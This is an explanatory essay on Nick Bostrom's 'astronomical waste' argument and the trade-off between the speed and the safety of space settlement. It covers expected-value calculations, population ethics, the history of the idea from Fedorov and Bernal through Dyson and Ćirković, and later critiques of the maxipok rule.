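# Astronomical waste and the choice between speed and safety in space expansion

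## The choice between speed and safety, and the terms it needs

Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused because humanity has not yet settled space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), arguing that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support enormous numbers of people living good lives, so every year of delay gives up lives that could have existed. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the energy lost in one year could have powered a civilisation like the present one for many billions of years.

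Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, although astronomical waste seems to be a reason to hurry. Humanity might never settle space, because it might first die out or fall into a condition it cannot escape. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically move the date of settlement by years or decades. He therefore estimated that cutting the risk of never arriving by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. An entry on speeding up development on the EA Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, describes the choice as one between "where we end up" and "how fast we get there".

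Both claims can be true, but they lead to different choices when a decision affects speed and safety in opposite directions, for instance when a technology that would allow expansion to start sooner could also destroy the people who build it. Someone who accepted only the claim about delay would press ahead, while someone who accepted both would slow down if that made the outcome safer. Much of the debate since 2003 has been about whether slowing down does make it safer.

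### Two senses of "astronomical waste"

Writers have used the term for two different losses. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* reserves it for the cost of late expansion, which is Bostrom's sense, and notes that many people who cite him mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion. Carl Shulman, for example, used it for what humanity would lose if an asteroid suddenly wiped it out, and Siebe Rozendal called extinction itself an astronomical waste. In both cases, expansion fails because nobody is left to settle the galaxies. In a flawed expansion, people settle them but use them badly.

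The difference matters because the loss from late expansion is a reason to go faster, while the loss from failed expansion is a reason to take care. The EA Forum entry suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for the loss from failed expansion. Below, "astronomical waste" means the loss from late expansion unless otherwise noted.

### Expected value and a small calculation

Comparing a certain loss with a change in a probability requires a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value. The expected value of an act A is the sum of P(o) × U(o) over all possible outcomes o, where P(o) is the probability of o if one does A and U(o) is how good o is.

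The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the values are instead 4 for carrying it, 8 for staying dry without it and 2 for getting wet, the order from best to worst is the same, but leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

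Nearly everyone who thinks space expansion would be good can agree that arriving early is better than arriving late, and that arriving late is better than never arriving. The choice between speed and safety also depends on how much worse never arriving is than arriving late, compared with how much worse arriving late is than arriving early.

Suppose settling the reachable universe promptly is worth 100, never settling it is worth 0, and humanity has an 80 percent chance of settling it. A precaution would raise the chance to 85 percent, but the delay it causes would reduce the value of settlement to 99.

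- Going at once is worth 0.80 × 100 = 80.
- Taking the precaution first is worth 0.85 × 99 = 84.15.

The precaution is clearly the better option. It would still be better if the delay reduced the value of success by 5 (0.85 × 95 = 80.75), but slightly worse if the delay reduced it by 6 (0.85 × 94 = 79.9). The two options tie at a loss of about 5.9, and the length of delay that causes this loss is the break-even delay. The same calculation can find how much safety a given delay must provide. If the delay reduces the value of success by 1, the precaution is worth taking if it raises the chance of success above about 80.8 percent.

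The precaution wins by the same proportion however large the total value is. The enormous number of lives that a year's delay forgoes is not, taken alone, a reason to rush, because a larger future raises the number of lives at risk in a catastrophe by the same factor. The comparison depends on the share of the total that a delay loses, and that share seems to be tiny. By the EA Forum's rough figures, the next decade of delay may lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of permanent catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times as much. The toy calculation assumes that delay loses a hundredth of the total, which is very generous to the case for speed.

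Not everyone accepts expected value as the right rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory but lists four main challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be measured against each other, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Unbounded value is the most troublesome here, because an argument that multiplies small probabilities by enormous values relies on the part of the theory where critics have the strongest case.

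### Existential risk

The 20 percent chance of failure in the calculation is an existential risk. Bostrom defines this as a risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. A world regime that froze technology for good would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. If a plague killed half of humanity but the survivors rebuilt over the next thousand years and then carried on, it would be terrible but not existential, because on the scale of galaxies it would only be a delay.

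Philosophers have not settled exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. One open question is whether to define a catastrophe by the potential it removes or by the expected value it removes. An event could make a very good future far less likely without making it impossible, which would greatly reduce expected value but, strictly speaking, leave the potential intact.

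Whichever definition is used, the permanence of the loss explains the example's odd arithmetic. The five extra percentage points multiply the value of everything at stake, although the precaution might take only a few years. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes the general point that an action against a near-term danger can have an expected value proportional to everything humanity might ever achieve.

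### Whose welfare counts

The size of the prize depends on whose welfare is counted, and the deepest disagreement is about people who may never exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes two perspectives. On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who might exist counts, including people whose existence depends on what is done now. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count, so failing to create someone is not a loss.

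The total view is the impersonal view that most naturally supports the argument. *Population Ethics*, an article in an online introduction to utilitarianism, defines the value of a population on this view as the number of people times their average welfare. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred people at level 5 are equally good, since each population totals 1,000. On the total view, adding a happy person makes the world better, so an empty galaxy that could hold happy people is a missed opportunity. The average view is also impersonal, but it counts only the average level of welfare, so filling a galaxy with people exactly as well off as the rest would add nothing.

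Jan Narveson, a philosopher who defended the person-affecting side, summarized it as "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." This view leaves almost the whole distant future out of consideration, for a reason Derek Parfit worked out in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*. He imagined a woman who will have a disabled child if she conceives now and a healthy one if she waits two months. If she waits, she will have a different child, so the first child cannot complain that conceiving him now made him worse off. Large policies similarly change who marries whom and when couples conceive, and after a few generations nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Parfit concluded that a person-affecting principle gives the further future no weight at all, and he thought that indefensible.

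A person who keeps the principle anyway has to redo the calculation. Let the 100 stand for what people alive today would gain if all of them lived to enjoy the results of expansion, and suppose that one in ten of them dies of old age while the precaution is under way. The possible gain then falls to 90. Taking the precaution is worth 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 and going at once is worth 80, so going at once is now better, even though the risks haven't changed. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die before they can benefit from expansion.

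### Linear value

Even people who count everyone's welfare can disagree about how fast value grows as a civilisation gets more resources. Linear value is the assumption that twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value, so the ten-billionth galaxy adds as much as the first. The essay *No Easy Eutopia* shows how demanding this assumption is. The affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach, holds about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, if the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to very good use.

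If value is linear, maximizing expected value can mean accepting alarming gambles. The same essay describes a choice between a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. With about 10²² stars within reach, a 1 in 100,000 chance of using them all well is worth, on a linear view, as much as using 10¹⁷ stars for certain, which is far more than the one star of the guaranteed utopia. Many people take that as a sign that something has gone wrong, and some of them respond by treating value as bounded, so that no future, however large, can be better than some fixed ceiling. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) attempts a theory on which value does not keep adding up linearly.

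A ceiling on value weakens Bostrom's claim that delay is a huge loss more than his claim that safety beats speed. Suppose that half of the reachable resources are enough to reach the ceiling. Then arriving late with 99 percent of them loses no value, while a catastrophe still loses all of it, so the precaution is worth the full 85 against 80. Only the first claim needs value to be close to linear in resources. A low ceiling does, however, make the whole future count for less compared with the needs of people alive now.

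### What the calculation takes for granted

The result of 84.15 against 80 depends on four assumptions, all of them contested, and later sections examine each in turn.

The argument assumes that the future would be good on balance. Bostrom thought this assumption undemanding, since people commonly suppose that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably secure at least tolerable conditions for its members. But if expansion would spread more misery than happiness, a precaution that makes it more likely does harm.

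The calculation also assumes that value adds up across time, as well as across people and places as discussed above, so a good life is equally valuable whenever it happens. For someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year, a century's delay would reduce the value of that future to about 37 percent of what it would have been, and no precaution could make up for the loss. Discounting is often thought of as a way to care less about the far future, but in this choice it is also a strong argument for haste.

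The example also assumes that delay makes success more likely. In practice, delay might expose humanity for longer to dangers unrelated to the new technology, such as nuclear war. If waiting lowered the chance of success from 80 percent to 78, its expected value would be 0.78 × 99, or about 77, and going at once would be both faster and safer.

Finally, the calculation gives failure a value of 0, as if the galaxies would stay empty for ever without humans. Bostrom limited his estimates to the local supercluster, and he noted that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation will have settled much of it first. If others would use the same resources to make something worth 60, going at once is worth 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 = 92, and taking the precaution is worth 0.85 × 99 + 0.15 × 60 = 93.15. The advantage of the precaution drops from 4.15 to 1.15. If the others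 would do just as well as humans, the precaution has no advantage, and only the small loss from delay remains.

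## The idea of filling space with life before 2003

Bostrom could describe unused starlight as a loss in 2003 because earlier writers had come to see space as a stock of energy and matter rather than a place to visit. They wanted it for different reasons, such as housing the resurrected dead, escaping a dying Sun and supporting more minds. Before 2002, though, hardly anyone asked how much would be lost by starting late.

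### Cosmism and Bernal's globes

Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian and philosopher, urged humanity to take up a "common task" of using future science to bring everyone who had ever died physically back to life, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*. The reunited families would then populate other planets, according to Google Arts & Culture's description of his posthumous book. Fedorov was a religious thinker, but he expected people to do the work. Dobieszewski stresses his distinction between a resurrection that God brings about for man and one that God accomplishes through man.

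Fedorov's reason for expansion was a duty to people who had already lived, whereas nearly all the value in Bostrom's argument comes from the lives of people who do not exist yet. Someone with a person-affecting view could accept Fedorov's reason and reject Bostrom's, provided that their view includes the dead among the people who matter morally.

Historians group Fedorov with several later Russian thinkers as the cosmists. The best known of them is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher who worked out the mathematics of rocket flight. In a 1911 letter quoted in his *Collected Works* (1948), he predicted that mankind would leave Earth "in pursuit of light and space" and eventually control the whole solar system. In his philosophical essays he held that all matter can feel to some degree, and that advanced beings would spread happiness by replacing forms of life that suffer. This is close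 to a utilitarian reason for expansion, but it is also alarming, since somebody would have to decide which forms of life to replace.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal relied on engineering instead of religious duty. He described hollow globes about ten miles across, each home to 20,000 or 30,000 people. Builders would hollow out an asteroid and use the material they removed for the first protective shell. A transparent skin would let in sunlight, machinery beneath it would turn the light into food and power, and the inhabitants would float in the open middle.

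Bernal saw that such globes would open up an enormous supply of energy. Even if humanity used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, he wrote, it would still waste all but one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. He expected people to turn other stars, which lose their energy about as fast as they can, into "efficient heat engines". He guessed that good management could prolong the life of the universe many millions of millions of times.

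Bernal's reasons for leaving Earth were practical. McCray (2015), in *Worldly Devils*, emphasizes his wish to escape its limited resources and unpredictable environment. Bernal also expected the globes to compete for sunlight and asteroids until some colony set out for another star. He complained about inefficiency but never about delay.

### Energy as the measure of a civilisation

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, suggested that astronomers look for aliens by looking for their waste heat. He reasoned that any civilisation they found would probably be millions of years older than ours, and that its population would have grown to the limits of its resources. To show that those limits lay far beyond a single planet, he did some arithmetic with our own solar system:

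- At 1 percent growth a year, population and industry would expand by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years.
- Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would make a shell two or three metres thick, enough to live on and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight.

Dyson later explained that he meant a swarm of separate objects, because a rigid shell would be mechanically impossible. He presented the idea as a guess about aliens and said he wasn't predicting what humans would do. He gave "Malthusian" pressure as the aliens' motive, which might explain why a species expands but doesn't make the expansion good.

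Four years later, the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by their energy use. He wanted to know how powerful a transmitter would have to be for astronomers on Earth to detect it. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, quotes his three types. A Type I civilisation uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity used at the time. Type II uses 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of its star, and Type III uses 4 × 10³⁷ watts, roughly the output of a galaxy.

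Carl Sagan and later writers raised the threshold for Type I towards a planet's whole energy supply, which left humanity at about 0.7. Nielsen points out that this contradicts Kardashev, who had put humanity at or near Type I. Kardashev had asked only how far away a civilisation's signals could be detected, but the revision made it easy to read the scale as a measure of progress, on which any unused starlight is a shortfall.

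In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building large rotating habitats whose spin would simulate gravity. An electromagnetic launcher would send most of the building material from the Moon, and mirrors would bring in sunlight. O'Neill thought the habitats could relieve crowding on Earth and let people move most industry away from its biosphere within about a century. Unlike Bernal, he was in a hurry, but mainly for the sake of people who would soon be living with pollution and shortages, and his case did not rest on how much life other galaxies could support. The political scientist Daniel Deudney later argued that settling space would make catastrophic war more likely.

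### Minds that outlast the stars

By the late 1970s the question had moved from how many people the Sun could support to how long minds could last. The physicist Steven Weinberg had written that the universe seemed more pointless the better he understood it. Dyson replied with a calculation in *Time without end* (1979). He assumed that the universe would expand and cool for ever, and that a mind depends on its structure, so it could exist in a material other than flesh.

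A creature of this kind could adapt to the cold by living more slowly. On Dyson's assumptions, the energy it uses per second falls with the square of its temperature, while its experience slows in proportion to its temperature. A creature at half the temperature uses a quarter of the power and lives half as fast, so each moment of experience needs half as much energy. Very cold creatures have trouble getting rid of waste heat, so Dyson proposed that they hibernate for a growing share of the time. A society as complex as present humanity could then have endless experience using about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

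If this were right, delay would matter much less. Losing a century of starlight would limit how large or complex a society could become, but not how long it could last. Dyson admitted that he was mixing physics with values, and the value he had in mind was "a constantly expanding domain of life, consciousness, and memory".

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler proposed a way for life to be eternal in a universe that collapses. He had argued in the 1980s that self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he imagined life filling the whole universe and steering its final collapse. Space would contract faster in some directions than in others, the resulting temperature differences would supply unlimited energy, and an infinite number of thoughts would fit into a finite time. Tipler called this final state the Omega Point and identified it with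 God. The minds there would simulate everyone who had ever lived, a computational version of Fedorov's resurrection. The plan required expansion because life would have to fill the universe to steer it. The 1998 discovery that cosmic expansion is speeding up counts heavily against both Tipler's collapse and Dyson's endless cooling.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that people would transfer their minds to machines and that their descendants would spread outward from the Sun, turning lifeless matter into mind. In that case, computing power would limit the population of space settlements, rather than food and air. Bostrom later cited Moravec's *Robot* (1999) for a low estimate of the human brain's processing power.

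Moravec had eager readers among the Extropians, a Californian movement that Max More and Tom Bell started in the late 1980s. The Extropians used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy and listed "boundless expansion" among their principles. They hoped that technology and free markets would remove the limits on lifespan, intelligence and living space. Effective accelerationism revived this hope in the 2020s.

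The Extropians' email list connects these ideas to the debate about delay. In *Re: Life in an Open Universe*, Sandberg (1998) answered another list member's questions about Dyson's 1979 paper. In *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, Walker (2002) announced to the list the first two papers of an online symposium in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he edited. One was *Astronomical Waste*, which Bostrom published in *Utilitas* in 2003. The other was by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade.

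### Ćirković's price for a century of delay

In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), Ćirković imagined a civilisation whose astronomers believe they have for ever, then discover that cosmic expansion is accelerating. They face a horizon beyond which they can never communicate and a minimum temperature that rules out Dyson's strategy, so they should start early. Ćirković assumed that an advanced civilisation would want as many "observer-moments", or short stretches of someone's experience, as it could get. He called this plausible but offered little argument for it.

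His estimate of the cost of delay doesn't use the horizon at all. It needs only the fact that stars burn. He supposed that humanity would one day use all the resources of the Local Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes ours, and that no other technological civilisation had arisen there first. He also supposed that settlement would follow the same course whenever it began. A century's delay then loses what the stars burn in that century, and he turned this into lives in four steps:

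- The supercluster shines about as brightly as 10¹² Suns, so it releases about 10⁴⁸ joules in a century.
- Processing one bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures. At 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, a century of starlight would cover about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits.
- Ćirković assumed that the civilisation would convert a tenth of the energy into computation, which leaves 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits.
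- He divided by 10²³ bits, Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being, and got about 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes.

He counted all the starlight to get the simplest possible estimate, one that did not depend on how anyone would build the equipment. Light that escapes into intergalactic space carries away energy that nobody can use again, and the rise in entropy measures that loss. The estimate covers only what physics would have allowed, since using the energy would require enclosing every star in the supercluster and running computers at the thermodynamic limit.

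Bostrom objected that no known technology comes close to this, and he called the assumption "radically unconservative" for an estimate meant as a lower bound. The objection seems right, because Ćirković's result is closer to an upper bound than a lower bound on what starlight could support, even though he left out nine-tenths of the energy.

The units are also a problem. Dyson's 10²³ bits is the entropy that a person produces in one moment of consciousness, which he took to last about a second. The division therefore gives seconds of human experience rather than lifetimes. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds, so on Ćirković's own assumptions the loss is about 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes per century. Bostrom repeated the larger figure as a number of lives, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he also made his own estimates by another method.

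Ćirković saw existential risk as a further reason to hurry. He thought that civilisations that have not spread out are easier to destroy, and that his figure therefore understated the loss from waiting. He suggested that humanity might already have lost a substantial fraction of all its possible observer-moments through excessive caution about colonisation. His estimate doesn't support that, because a century of starlight is less than a ten-millionth of the starlight that remains.

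### Religious and colonial roots

Critics have emphasized this ancestry. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, describes Silicon Valley's hopes for space, AI and immortality as an "ideology of technological salvation". He thinks it attracts powerful people because it reduces every problem to a technical one, suits their business interests and promises an escape from death and other human limits. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), put Extropianism, cosmism and longtermism in one family of ideologies, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics.

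The religious element is plain in Fedorov and Tipler. The encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* presents Fedorov's programme for regulating nature as the fulfilment of a biblical commandment. It is much harder to show that the cosmists directly influenced the argument about delay. Ćirković's bibliography includes Dyson and Tipler but not Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky or Bernal. The argument's link to the Extropians is firmer, since their mailing list carried the announcement of both papers. Young (2012), in *The Russian Cosmists*, calls Fedorov's ideas fascinating but would not insist that anyone live by them.

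Colonial language is also easy to find. Dyson wrote in 1960 of aliens in search of "lebensraum", and Ćirković opened his paper with Francis Bacon's phrase about "the enlarging of the bounds of human empire". European settlers often justified taking land by claiming that its inhabitants were letting it go to waste. That history is a reason to be wary when philosophers describe galaxies as wasted.

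But an argument can be sound even if it grew out of disreputable ideas. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the planets' orbits partly for mystical reasons, and astronomers accept his laws because they fit the observations. The colonial comparison likewise depends on the facts. It is strongest if the galaxies have inhabitants, because settlers wronged the people who already lived on the land. Ćirković simply assumed that his supercluster had no other technological civilisation.

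Where an idea came from matters more when nobody can check whether it is true. Nobody can check whether a future civilisation could run minds on starlight at close to perfect efficiency, so the answer is a matter of judgement. Outsiders should probably trust that judgement less when it comes from people who have long hoped the answer is yes.

Becker also argues, apart from anyone's motives, that radiation and toxic soil would make Mars a terrible place to live, and that growth in energy use can't go on forever. Conditions on Mars are a serious problem for anyone who plans to move there soon, but Ćirković's estimate doesn't require anyone to live on a planet. Doubts about whether a computer could host a mind are a much bigger problem for his estimate, because he counted people by the bits they process. Bostrom allowed for those doubts by making a separate estimate that counts only biological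 humans.

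## Bostrom's 2003 argument about the cost of delay

### Lives lost per second

Bostrom wanted an estimate that did not depend on computers working at the limits of physics. He therefore started from the number of stars and from machines that other writers had already described in some detail:

- The Virgo Supercluster, another name for the Local Supercluster, contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. This figure comes from a 2002 manuscript by R. J. Bradbury and relies on advanced nanotechnology.
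- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.
- The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. He thought that simulating the minds' surroundings would take little extra computing power.

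Bostrom's result is close to Ćirković's, which converts to about 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes per century. The agreement is partly luck, because Bostrom's estimate of the computation available from each star was about a million times lower, but so was his estimate of the computation needed to run each mind.

His other estimate counts only biological humans. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at once, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives, more than a thousand times the Earth's present population.

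On either count, speeding up technology looks like the best thing anyone could do. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, and Bostrom remarked that few other philanthropic causes could match that.

Bostrom thought non-utilitarians should care about the loss too. This includes people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided they think one person's good counts no less because many others are also doing well, and that a good counts the same whenever it happens. These conditions can be relaxed somewhat. Even if part of what matters is diversity, which grows more slowly as the population rises, the loss is still enormous as long as some other important part keeps adding up as people are added.

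### Why the risk of failure outweighs delay

Bostrom turned this case for speed into a case for safety in a single paragraph. He claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. He did not derive this figure, but the derivation is easy.

Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate v until a fixed date, T years after the earliest possible settlement. Settling on time produces v × T, and settling d years late produces v × (T − d), so the delay costs a share d/T of the total. Now let p be the chance of success without a precaution and p + Δp the chance with it. The precaution is worth its delay if

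(p + Δp) × (T − d) > p × T,

which means that d must be less than T × Δp ÷ (p + Δp). Since p + Δp can't exceed 1, the break-even delay is always at least Δp × T. With T at a billion years and Δp at one percentage point, that is ten million years. If the chance of success starts at only 50 percent, it is nearly twenty million.

The rate v cancels, so both population estimates give the same exchange rate. On the larger estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain 10⁴⁵ lives. One percent of that is 10⁴³ lives, while a year's delay loses 10³⁶.

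Bostrom overstated the result slightly when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement would outweigh any effect on its date. Under the formula, a year's delay is worth accepting to cut risk by one in a billion, but not by one in a trillion. A threshold this low hardly matters for a policy that slows down all of humanity, but it could matter to an individual donor, whose effect on either the probability or the date is tiny. Bringing settlement forward by an hour is worth about as much as cutting the risk by one part in ten trillion, and it is not obvious which of the two a given donation would do.

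### When the exchange rate changes

The ten-million-year figure assumes that value accrues at a constant rate. If the rate grows as settlers spread, a delay of d years still removes d years from the total, but they are the last and most valuable ones. A rate that rises linearly from zero ends at twice its average, so the delay loses twice as much value. The break-even figure then falls to five million years, which still easily supports Bostrom's conclusion.

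The fixed end date matters more. If a civilisation would last a billion years from whenever it began, starting a century late would lose no value on an impersonal view that doesn't discount the future, because the same history would happen later. Delay loses value only if something outside the civilisation's control, such as the stars' supply of fuel, is running down in the meantime.

The most fragile condition by far is that waiting adds no risk of its own. Suppose that humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction per century while it waits. A hundred-year delay then cancels a one-percentage-point gain in safety, and the break-even delay falls from ten million years to about a hundred. When speed and safety conflict in practice, the main drawback of waiting is therefore likely to be exposure to other dangers, and the wasted starlight is trivial by comparison.

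A danger that continued after settlement would also make the future less valuable. A reader commenting on *The discount rate is not zero*, an EA Forum post, pointed out that a definite and constant annual risk would cut the value of the cosmic endowment by many orders of magnitude. At 1 percent per century, a civilisation can expect to last about 10,000 years instead of a billion. The break-even delay is still about a hundred years, but a percentage point of safety is worth only a hundred-thousandth as much, so ordinary good causes can compete with it. The loss is this large only if the risk is certain to persist. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that a civilisation spread over many stars would become practically indestructible, the expected value falls only about tenfold.

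Discounting has a similar effect. Bostrom wrote that the loss from delay would remain enormous even with some discounting of future goods, and he thought the possibility of affecting infinitely many people might force utilitarians to accept some discounting. But his exchange rate between safety and delay is much more sensitive to discounting than the size of the loss is. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a year's delay loses about 1 percent of the total value, so a percentage point of safety is worth roughly one year of delay.

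### Flow and stock

In his lives-per-second figures, Bostrom treats the resources of space as a flow. A star burns its fuel at the same rate whether or not anyone collects its light, and light that isn't collected as it passes can't be used later.

Unburnt hydrogen is a stock, like the water in a reservoir, so settlers who arrive late can still use whatever has not been lost in the meantime. The number of lives the hydrogen could support per second is therefore a poor measure of the loss from delay, since most of those lives could still happen later.

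The two pictures give very different exchange rates. Ćirković put the ordinary matter in the supercluster at about 10¹⁵ solar masses and its luminosity at several times 10¹² Suns. If all that matter could be used as fusion fuel, the stars would take tens of trillions of years to burn it at their present rate. A year's delay would then waste less than a ten-trillionth of the supply, compared with the billionth that the formula gives when T is a billion years.

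That is too optimistic. Much of the matter is thin gas between the galaxies, which may be impossible to gather, and a civilisation would need some way to stop stars from burning. The expansion of space also carries distant galaxies out of reach. Still, the better a civilisation can store resources, the less it loses by delaying. Bostrom's exchange rate is therefore conservative in this respect, because he based it on the lifespan of galaxies and did not account for storage.

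Paul Christiano, in a 2013 blog post also called *Astronomical waste*, bounded the loss without choosing between the two pictures. The universe is at least 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if its accessible value were falling by much more than one part in 10 billion per year. At that rate, an extra percentage point of safety is worth a delay of 100 million years. This rule of thumb assumes that we don't live at an unusual moment in cosmic history. Measurements of the actual losses are better evidence, but the bound is a useful check on claims that the next few decades of starlight are very valuable.

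### People alive today

All of this counts the welfare of people who don't exist yet. Bostrom separately considered a utilitarian who does not count failing to create them as a loss. For that utilitarian, the answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live to see space settled.

Suppose first that nobody alive in 2003 could live long enough to use much of space's resources. Extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive at the time. Bostrom called this a large disaster in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On a person-affecting view, which doesn't count the loss of potential lives, preventing extinction would be very important but would not dominate everything else. A philanthropist would have to work out case by case where her money did most good.

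But some people now alive might survive that long if medicine learned to halt ageing or if machine intelligence greatly accelerated technology. Bostrom argued that forecasts of these advances have been so unreliable that nobody should put the chance below about 1 percent. The size of the benefit is less clear. Extra money does little for people who are already comfortable, and he observed that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. Future technology might turn resources into welfare much more effectively by expanding people's mental powers and extending their subjective lifespans. A 1 percent chance of a billion years of such life is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years that a person with an ordinary lifespan would lose to extinction.

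This step is weaker than the rest of the paper. The poor record of forecasting is a good reason not to rule out a cure for ageing, but the argument also depends on the people saved receiving a large share of the galaxies and continuing to benefit from more life and more resources without limit. One percent is not obviously a cautious figure for all of that together, and someone who doubts it is left with the 40 years.

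If the step succeeds, safety matters greatly to people alive today, but so does speed, because anyone who dies before the technology arrives gets no benefit from it. Bostrom did not say how much delay a given cut in risk would justify in this case, but a rough estimate is possible. A little under 1 percent of the people alive die each year, so if the technology would save everyone still living when it arrived, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only a year or two. Bostrom worked out this trade-off in much more detail in 2026.

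### From outweighing delay to minimising risk

Bostrom then said that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, and that "maximise expected utility" could be shortened to "minimise existential risk". Some early readers readily agreed. In June 2007, a stock market speculator named Peter wrote on his Bayesian Investor Blog that the conclusion was almost too obvious to need repeating, and considered two ways it might fail.

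One objection was that intelligent life might already occupy most of the universe. Peter thought that only a very high probability of this would defeat the argument, and he had seen no plausible case for one. The other objection was that population growth might leave future people with lives barely worth living. He judged that this risk would have to be well above 50 percent to change where philanthropists should focus. That seems about right for lives of roughly zero value, because a 50 percent chance of such a future only halves the expected value of expansion, and it halves the expected loss from delay as well. If future lives might be much worse than nothing, a smaller probability could be enough to change philanthropists' focus.

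Neither objection touches the weakest part of the inference. Bostrom had compared safety with speed, and showing that safety beats speed does not show that it beats everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the gap precise. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these to P₁ and K₁ improves the expected value of the future by

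(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving future better. If T is a billion years, a ten-year delay lowers K by one part in a hundred million, so almost any change in P outweighs it. But some actions might change K by several percent.

The paper's example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If the best available future without this government is worth 100, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and forming the government has an expected value of 95. Someone who only minimised existential risk would choose the government even though its expected value is 4 lower.

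In 2013, Nick Beckstead had proposed amending Bostrom's argument for a similar reason. Bostrom replied that existential risk is most useful as a concept when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he suggested that many good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. If so, K hardly varies and minimising risk is the right policy. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care, or who deliberately avoids finding out. A more ordinary possibility is that groups with different values divide up space between them. The future's value could then fall almost anywhere between very good and very bad, depending on how much each group gets.

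Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper on the EA Forum, noted that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out. Most surviving futures would then be about equally good, and survival would again be what mattered. Whether dividing up space undermines Maxipok therefore depends on how many groups there are.

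Another commenter objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so one counterexample can't refute it. Bostrom had called it at best a rule of thumb. The commenter also suspected that most ways of permanently missing the best futures would leave less than a tenth of their value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. This is a reasonable defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb, but in 2003 he told utilitarians to focus all their efforts on reducing existential risk, and showing that existential risk matters more than delay isn't enough to justify that.

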